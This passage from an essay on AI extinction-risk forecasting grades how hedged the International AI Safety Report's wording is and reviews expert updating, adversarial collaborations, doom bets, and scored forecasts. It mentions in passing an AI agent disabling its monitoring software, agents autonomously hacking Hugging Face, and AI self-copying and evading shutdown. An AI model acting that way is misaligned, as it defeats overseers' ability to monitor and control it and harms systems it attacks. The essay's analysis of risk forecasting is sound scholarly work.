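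| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Expert opinion on likelihood "varies greatly" | None | Poor: almost any set of opinions would fit |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | Some systems "may soon become goal-oriented invasive species" | Fair: it points to real agents, but not to how they would outlast attempts to remove them | Poor: "may" and "soon" could mean almost anything |

Statements about the future get the worst grades for hedging, whether they are calm or alarming. "Hotly disputed" is no easier to prove wrong than "extinction-level threat", even though it sounds more responsible.

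### Is the caution in the evidence or in the committee?

Bengio's team may sound cautious simply because the evidence is thin. Most of it comes from artificial experiments, and nobody has seen an AI system do everything that loss of control would require together. The same writers are direct about other dangers, stating, for instance, that criminals and state-linked hackers are actively using AI. Uuk and colleagues, who had no panel of national nominees to satisfy, reviewed much the same kind of evidence on loss of control and were no bolder, calling it "weakly plausible".

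The other explanation is that a hundred people with different views can agree only on the mildest wording. None of them has a formal veto, but a chair who wants sceptics, pessimists and 30 governments to stay involved will probably avoid any sentence that would make one of them leave.

That pressure doesn't always produce mild language. The word "extinction" and the comparison of AI agents to invasive species both survived, in statements that *some experts* give credence to extinction and that there are *fears* of invasive species. Someone who thinks AI could never wipe out humanity can still sign such a sentence, because other people undeniably think it could. Large committees seem to settle on the wording that is hardest to dispute, and a statement about what people believe is much harder to dispute than one about what AI will do.

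The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the report. The description of what current systems can do looks like a fair reading of the evidence, since it became more worrying as experimental results came in and the writers explained why. The wording about likelihood looks more like the work of a committee, since it changed twice without explanation and ended up vaguer than it began.

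A reader can allow for this by giving more weight to the specific findings than to the overall tone. But they would be wrong to assume that the experts privately think the danger is much greater, because a committee report tones down the views of members who find the idea silly as well as those of the most worried members.

### What "experts disagree" leaves out

Suppose that 90 out of 100 experts put the chance of loss of control at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 50%. Their average is about 5%. If instead ten experts say 0.1% and 90 say 50%, the average is about 45%. A government would want to act very differently in these two cases, but in both it is true that opinion "varies greatly" and that some experts find the idea implausible while others think it deserves attention.

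In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. That difference might reflect the balance of opinion, or it might only mean that worried people write more papers. Surveys such as Grace's have many flaws, but they at least show how many people hold each view.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is real. The first edition referred to the likelihood of active loss of control "in the next several years". The second gives no time frame, so an expert thinking about 2030 and another thinking about 2100 could appear to disagree even if they would give the same answers about both dates. So could two experts who interpret "extremely costly" differently. Bengio and colleagues usefully explain that people differ about future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave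 and where companies will deploy them, but they don't indicate which of the three matters most.

Leaving the numbers out is defensible. The *Interim Report* pointed out that there was no agreed method for assessing the likelihood, and that scientists' opinions "cannot replace this research". Many people would also repeat a number from an official report without its caveats, as they did in January 2024 with the 5% from the survey of AI researchers. But Bengio's team could have asked their own contributors for estimates and published the full range, with the question, the time frame and a warning that these were only opinions.

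Officials learn that the likelihood is uncertain and the severity potentially extreme, which is true whether the risk is one in ten thousand or one in three. In the earlier example, delaying a dangerous kind of AI was worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above 4%. An official who accepted the figures in that example could read every edition of the report and still not know whether most of its contributors think the chance is above or below 4%.

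## Checking whether a source changes its mind

The *International AI Safety Report* changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" without explaining why, so readers couldn't tell whether the change reflected new information or only new wording. Individuals are often easier to check, because some publish both their old view and their new one. A reader can then ask whether the evidence justified a change of that size.

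### How far should evidence move someone?

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that an AI agent has tried to switch off the software that monitors it. She thinks such an incident had a 60% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. That makes it twice as likely if the danger is real, so her odds should double to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. If she stays at 20%, she is ignoring evidence. If she jumps to 80%, she is treating the incident as 16 times as likely if the danger is real, although her own estimates make it only twice as likely.

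If an incident would raise her estimate, the absence of one should lower it. By her own figures, a quiet year had a 40% chance if the danger is real and a 70% chance if it isn't, so it should lower her odds to 1 to 7, or 12.5%. Before the year begins, she has a 36% chance of ending it at 33% and a 64% chance of ending it at 12.5%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 20%, which is where she started, and this must hold for anyone whose estimates are consistent. Someone who is confident that they will be more worried next year should therefore raise their estimate now.

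A person can also hear alarming news and rightly barely change their estimate. If the woman had thought the incident 90% likely in a dangerous world and 80% likely in a safe one, it should raise her estimate of the danger only from 20% to 22%. "I expected that" is a fair reply, though it is much more convincing from someone who said so beforehand.

Frequent revision doesn't by itself make a source credible. If an estimate rises with every frightening headline and falls again a month later, most of the change probably reflects fashion. Revisions are also harder to see when an estimate is close to 0% or 100%. Evidence that moves one person from 20% to 33% would move another from 99% to 99.5%, and equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower the second person's estimate only to 98%.

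### Who has moved, and why

On 1 April 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because survival was "unattainable". Kraus describes his pessimism as stable since then. A consistent person who is 99% sure of doom should expect to stay roughly that sure. He can't give himself more than a 2% chance of ever dropping to 50%, because a 2% chance of having 50% doubt already accounts for all of his current 1% doubt. We therefore can't tell from several years without a visible change whether a pessimist is careful or impossible to persuade.

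His longer record is more revealing. In 2000 he wanted to build a superintelligence and now he wants to ban it, so he has changed his mind on a major question at least once. Critics also point to his early forecast of a nanotechnology disaster by 2010. A wrong date shouldn't count against someone forever, but he has kept much of the scenario. His 2022 list of reasons for despair still describes microscopic machines killing everyone, though now an AI designs them. He also kept his conclusion despite his mistake about neural networks.

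Carlsmith's move from 5% to above 10% took his odds from 1 to 19 to at least 1 to 9, as if he had met evidence slightly more than twice as likely if the danger is real. It is a sensible size for a revision, and he left the old figure on the record. It would be more useful to know which of his six premises had moved. Raising both of his 40% premises to 56% would be enough, for example, and other people could then argue about whether events had justified it. (Some of the change may reflect his mood rather than any evidence, as he would probably admit.)

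The forecasts behind *AI 2027* are much wider than its title suggests. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195. For Eli Lifland, another author, the same range ran from 2028 to 2165. Such wide ranges reflect how little anyone knows, but they also mean that hardly any arrival date would show the forecasts to be wrong. To see whether the two men are updating, a reader has to track how much probability they put on the next few years.

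Gowers gives the fullest account of changing his mind. His main argument against Yudkowsky in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. The standard reply is Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a chess program, which only has to act as if it wants to win. Gowers says he hadn't looked further because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities he might discover. He wondered whether he could look his baby grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% risk and did little about it. People rarely admit to a motive like that, and it is a good reason to give his earlier view less weight. His new view is less clear, because he gives no probability.

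Some of this could be fashion among mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, gave up research for AI safety and invited Gowers onto an advisory panel. Another mathematician gave Gowers Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner. A month before Gowers's post, 42 mathematicians, all Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger of AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says mathematicians can see "independently" that the speed of AI development is very worrying.

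The 42 have certainly seen for themselves how good AI has become at mathematics, but that is much weaker evidence about whether AI would turn against people. They also work in the same field, so their opinions are probably not independent. Gowers's account is more useful than a signature because he names the arguments that persuaded him, along with an incident, the attack on Hugging Face, whose more disturbing details he had been "too lazy" to read about. Readers can examine these and judge whether they should have persuaded him.

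### Eight weeks of argument

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for concern, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues).

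It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The organisers found the 11 worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31 hours.

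They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end, and argument caused only part of that small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another of the six had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which the question didn't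 cover.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, each group's summary of the other's case largely matched the other's own. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90%, the worried group at 88%). But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

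Much of the dispute was about starting assumptions. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades, while the worried group thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans would keep living safely beside something much smarter than they are.

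A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result counted against the worried side. If a long argument fails to persuade smart people with a good record of prediction, he wrote, it is nowhere near good enough. He added that superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake, whereas people in AI safety may be attached to believing their work is among the most important in history. He has a point about the incentives. But the sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade most of their opponents, and nobody has shown that skill at forecasting the next year or two carries over to 2100.

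### What each side said would move it

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all of which could happen by 2030. They turned the best suggestions into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if it happened. The table gives the median estimates. The worried group started at a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the sceptics at 0.10%.

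| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance it happens | Worried: estimate if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: estimate if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few others as famous | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.20% |
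| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Company investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |

The first event happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Neither group had thought this likely, though the sceptics had given it twice the chance that the worried group had. Both had said that it would hardly matter to them. Yet eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the 42 Fellows were citing the speed of AI's progress as a reason for alarm. The Fellows may have been right to react more strongly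 than the two groups had expected to, since most participants in 2023 had spent no more than ten minutes on the question.

Whether the third event happened is arguable. The question counted autonomous hacking as seeking power, and OpenAI's agents did hack autonomously when they attacked Hugging Face. But the question also required the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, which is more than stopping one group of agents. Investment in AI has gone the opposite way, and single companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

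The METR question was the best the study found for reducing the disagreement between the two sides. A yes would multiply the typical sceptic's estimate by ten. In October 2026, METR's reviewers still thought that limited capabilities were the main reason Anthropic's models posed little risk, which suggests that the answer so far is no. If it is still no at the end of 2030, the worried group's median would fall to about 23%. The sceptics' estimates would hardly change, because they never expected a yes. For one representative pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close the gap by about 5% on average.

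Each group also said it would learn most from people like itself. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's estimate would drop to 6%, while the typical sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, so this pattern needn't be tribal. But it does mean that a whole group can change its estimates together because of a few members' reasoning.

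People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. Most of the worried participants said that new AI policies would not affect their estimates much, but several later lowered them because policymakers were paying attention. When they had ten minutes to think about the two growing disasters, their median answer was that these would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, their median answer was that the disasters would lower it to 17%, perhaps because some expected people to be frightened into acting. An actual change of mind, with a date and a reason, is therefore better evidence than a promise to change, though a promise is still useful.

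### How much a change of mind shows

Most participants in the collaboration passed the updating test. They could state their opponents' case and name events that would move them, and some revised their numbers and explained why. They still ended far apart. Moving a typical sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take nearly eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Two people who start that far apart can both update perfectly and still disagree for decades, so the test can't show which of them is right.

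Those participants are not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports the answers of 29 scholars from 13 such projects on various subjects. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. So holding the same view after eight weeks with an opponent is weak evidence of a closed mind.

Among individuals, the test is best at identifying people whose reasons others can check. Gowers does well on it, and Carlsmith does fairly well. It can't show whether Yudkowsky is stubborn or merely consistent, because both would look much the same from outside. But he tends to keep his conclusion when his argument for it changes, and that is a better reason for doubt than his steady pessimism.

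Institutions are harder to judge because they publish their revisions as new editions and seldom explain why a view changed. A new edition may have different authors, and a new survey round has different respondents, so the published view can change without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic did better than most by giving its reasons when it raised its misalignment rating. When an institution doesn't explain a change, readers have to compare the two editions and check whether new evidence accompanies the new wording.

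## Checking bets and scored forecasts

Bets and scored forecasts are harder to reinterpret afterwards than a new edition of a report, because someone loses money or gets a bad score. They work well for questions about next year's AI models, but bets work less well for extinction, because no one would be left to collect if it happened.

### How to bet on the end of the world

Suppose a pessimist bets an optimist $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030. The pessimist has to pay if he loses, but he can't collect if he wins, because both of them will be dead. He should refuse this bet at any odds, even if he is 99% sure of doom, so his refusal is no evidence that he doubts it.

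In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 as part of a bet on whether AI will end the world (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless non-aligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid in advance so that Yudkowsky could spend the money before the world ended if he was right. The terms require that no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would also win if AI took over but left some people alive there.

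Whether this is a good deal for Yudkowsky depends on interest rates as well as on the chance of doom. If p is the chance of doom and r is the yearly interest rate after inflation, then over 13 years he breaks even when

$100 = (1 − p) × $200 ÷ (1 + r)¹³, which means p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

| Real interest rate | Chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
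| 5.5% | About 0% |

At 5% interest, Yudkowsky should accept the bet even if he thinks doom is only 7% likely. Above 5.5%, he should accept even if he thinks doom is impossible, as should anyone with credit card debt. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Another economist, Scott Sumner, commented that without the publicity "it's really just a loan". Observers who don't know what interest rate Yudkowsky had in mind can learn almost nothing about his beliefs from his acceptance.

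Caplan's side of the bet is no clearer, because he also has to consider whether Yudkowsky will pay. With a 2% interest rate and no risk of default, Caplan should expect to profit if he puts the probability of doom below 35%. If there is a 20% chance that he never gets his money, the threshold falls to 19%. One commenter suggested that the risk of default is connected to Yudkowsky's views on AI, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2030.

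Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, including one that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Caplan had won all of his, so Yudkowsky joked that he could save the world by getting Caplan to bet on its survival. (A perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. As another commenter pointed out, anyone can build one by betting ten economists that there won't be hyperinflation.)

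A shorter bet is more informative because interest has less time to build up. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Greg Colbourn accepted $250 in return for repaying $500, adjusted for inflation, with the same end date. Over four years, slightly longer than the bet has to run, the break-even chance of doom is 46% at 2% interest and 39% at 5%. If Colbourn thought doom impossible, the bet would make sense for him only at a real interest rate of about 19%. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo describes a similar bet with Colbourn for €10,000 that ends in 2027. Grilo guesses that the risk of extinction is about one in ten million a year. Colbourn had told him that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom.

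Caplan asks why pessimists don't borrow as much as they can and enjoy their last years. Colbourn wrote in the comments on Grilo's post that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%. At that rate, someone who borrows $100 for four years owes $146. Ignoring inflation, he can expect to repay less than he borrowed only if the chance of doom in that time is above 32%. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of doom at more than 10% over a decade, would probably ruin himself by borrowing on those terms. Caplan's question is fair to ask of people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a date. Many pessimists would also rather spend money on preventing the disaster than on enjoying the time before it.

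An older bet comes closer to testing their thesis. A commenter on Caplan's post says he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates non-aligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit only if he puts the chance of that outcome below 1%. If he thought such a superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving while the bet was live, he would have to put the chance of surviving it below 2%. That is about as confident as he is in his book, but accepting $10 is weak evidence of what he believed.

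### Four forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano bet on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. The stake was credibility rather than money. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, which Christiano later took to mean exactly 16%.

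In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI gave its model the same two 4.5-hour sessions that the students had, with no internet. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had forecast the same achievement, so there are four forecasts to score. The last column gives the Brier score each forecast would have received if AI had failed.

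| Forecaster | Chance given to gold by 2025 | Brier score | If AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |

Yudkowsky did best, but a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten all of them. The ranking would have been reversed if the models had solved one problem fewer. Epoch AI argues that the result was largely luck, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had managed. If the exam had included two very hard problems, the superforecasters would have scored well.

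Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did. If this were the only evidence, an observer who had trusted them equally should afterwards trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Some readers thought this was far too big a change because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed. He described his forecast as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Yudkowsky's lost bet on AlphaGo, where he underestimated AI, should count too.

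Christiano had also written down in advance how much a gold medal would change his forecasts, a precise commitment that few people in this debate have made. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a question that would expose their deeper disagreement, but found none that would "resolve before the end of days". One candidate was whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before any catastrophe, which Yudkowsky thought was more likely on Christiano's view. Christiano was willing to bet on this but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

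Other people have since bet on growth. The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) ask whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on yes, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Ignoring interest, the yes side breaks even at 20%. With stakes this large and an official statistic to settle it, the bet is good evidence of what the bettors believe about growth. It is poor evidence of what they believe about doom, because a pessimist who expects AI to kill everyone before it makes anyone rich should side with the sceptics. (He would then have the usual trouble collecting.)

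Caplan describes a $5,000 bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad, so the bet covers both. It runs until the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether Karnofsky has won.

### How the 2022 tournament scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, including the one about the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores all 38. Four were about AI benchmarks, including a set of competition mathematics problems and a broad test of knowledge. Domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI achieved on these four benchmarks, and superforecasters gave 9.7%.

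Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were less accurate than the experts about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

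Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no disaster gets excellent scores until a disaster happens, so a good score on questions like these is weak evidence that a forecaster would predict one.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so people who forecast AI well might still be better at judging its dangers. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who make the same forecasts for 2025 will get the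 same score, so their scores can't show which of them is right about 2100.

Better questions might help. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find near-term questions whose answers would change people's views on AI risk. The interviews produced 75 questions.

### Does skill at forecasting AI carry over to forecasting catastrophe?

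Forecasters have underestimated AI for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

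Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the pattern has continued. In late 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Todd, who writes about AI, also scored his own forecasts, and he had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

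This record matters for forecasts of catastrophe because most accounts of AI catastrophe begin with powerful AI. Estimates of the danger that were low partly because people expected slow progress should now rise. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. That would raise their estimate from 0.38% to at least 1.5%, half of what the AI experts gave without that assumption. So the superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress account for some of their optimism, but probably not all of it.

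The other steps are harder to forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people in AI safety predicted capabilities well by expecting straight lines on graphs to continue, and that there are no such lines for politics, economics and culture. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves, followed by agents, but his forecasts about politics and culture were mostly wrong. This is a serious limitation because whether AI causes a catastrophe depends a great deal on how governments and companies respond to it.

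Sceptics have also been right about some things. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. People who doubted that AI would transform society quickly have therefore done better than those who doubted it would get good at mathematics.

The little evidence about which forecasters worry more is mixed. In the tournament, people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. But a commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that some forecasters with outstanding records, including a group called Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and that he might have noticed it because he was worried himself.

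A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is a reason to trust someone on Carlsmith's first premise, that it becomes possible to build dangerous AI, but a much weaker reason to trust them on his later premises.

Forecasts of catastrophe itself would be a more direct test, and one can be checked soon. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, told an audience in Toronto in November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a more checkable forecast from the same lecture. Christiano put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI misalignment will stop people from going about life normally, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering from the collateral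 damage.

If life is normal in November 2027, Christiano, who said 20%, will score 0.04, and somebody who said 1% will score 0.0001. The gap between those scores exaggerates the evidence against Christiano, because a normal year is only 99 ÷ 80, or about 1.24, times as likely on the second person's view as on his. If both repeated their forecasts every year and nothing happened, the odds against his view would grow about eightfold in ten years.

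### Asking AI models to forecast smaller harms

Less extreme disasters happen more often, so forecasts of them are easier to score. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models forecast how much harm AI will do. AIRO started with four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and takes the median of their answers (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The models make new forecasts every week. Each one searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

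At launch, the median chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute's human experts had given 2%.

Nobody will be able to score those numbers for a long time, but AIRO also covers cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and incidents involving misaligned AI. Harford says its scale starts at losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. He likes this feature because we can observe smaller losses, and they may tell us something about larger risks. Suppose the models gave a 10% chance to each of 20 separate harms, and eight happened instead of the expected two. We would have good reason to think their forecasts of bigger disasters were also too low.

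That reasoning works only if large disasters have much the same causes as small ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence might cause no trouble until it was sure of winning. The thresholds also mix deaths with monetary damage, as Saeri and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe did. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage.

AI models have become good at ordinary forecasting. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that they couldn't compete with the best humans, but his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in a major tournament that August. (He has been working with a company that makes one of them.) The institute announced in July that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on its own benchmark. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, is less impressed, because some of the benchmark's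 questions come with the current price from a prediction market, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested, human or AI, reliably beat that price. A forecaster can do respectably on such questions by staying close to the market price. There is no useful market price for extinction, for the same reason that a plain bet on it doesn't work.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, identifies two more weaknesses. When the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, which make up much of the debate about AI risk. Forecasts of AI progress also remain too cautious. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. AIRO's low figure for 2030 may be too low for the same reason, since its models' estimate is about 1.4 times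 as high when they assume faster progress over the next six months.

### Which institutions stake anything?

Insurers routinely stake money on their estimates of risk, and lose it if they charge too little. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would produce estimates from firms used to thinking about rare disasters. But pricing a hypothetical disaster doesn't commit an insurer to paying for a real one, and no insurer could pay out after extinction. The exercise would be most useful for disasters that cost billions but that the insurance industry would survive.

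Most other institutions risk only their reputations if they are wrong, and some barely risk that. The *International AI Safety Report* gives no probability of loss of control, so nobody can score it on that question. The Forecasting Research Institute does better because it publishes its forecasters' results even when they are embarrassing. The AI Futures Project also made forecasts that others can check, in *AI 2027*. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as that scenario predicted. This is a good result for a scenario that many people considered absurd, but it concerns the speed of AI progress, not the disaster at the end.

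AI companies have staked more money on AI than anyone else, but that is a bet that AI will be profitable. The thresholds in their safety frameworks are the closest they come to a bet on safety. As in a bet, the company describes an observable event in advance and accepts a consequence if it happens. But the company usually decides for itself whether the event has happened, and it can change the terms before it has to act. Thresholds also don't include probabilities, so readers can't tell from them how likely the company thinks it is that a model will become dangerous.

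Companies could easily fix the last problem by stating their forecasts as probabilities. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" that it would meet its goal for testing its weapons filters, and it did. If it had said 60% instead, its forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.16. Before testing each new model, a company could also publish the probability that the model will cross each threshold, and let an outside evaluator such as METR decide whether it did. After a dozen models, outsiders would have a record to judge, and a company that was repeatedly surprised by its own models would find it harder to call their risk low.

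## Finding out what people in the movement believe

Nobody can publish a forecast for the whole AI risk movement the way a company can publish its own. The movement has no membership list, and its best-known figures, such as Yudkowsky, speak only for themselves. Finding out whether their views are typical requires surveying many people, and the result depends on who gets asked.

### Who counts?

The narrowest definition of the movement covers people who work on preventing a catastrophe. A wider one adds AI researchers who think the risk is serious but work on something else. Over half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey fit the wider definition if "serious" means at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey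 favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

The widest group is the worried public, and its size depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 American adults told the pollster YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in June 2026, only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). AI hardly became less frightening in those eight months, so much of the difference probably comes from the wording and the choice of respondents.

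Few of these people treat the danger as urgent. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and did rank AI that high. The worried public also thinks extinction is more likely than most of the people who work on the problem do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% would presumably tell Jain's pollsters that it was unlikely.

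Critics who call the movement apocalyptic usually have in mind the people who work on the problem, so theirs are the opinions to measure.

### The Summit poll

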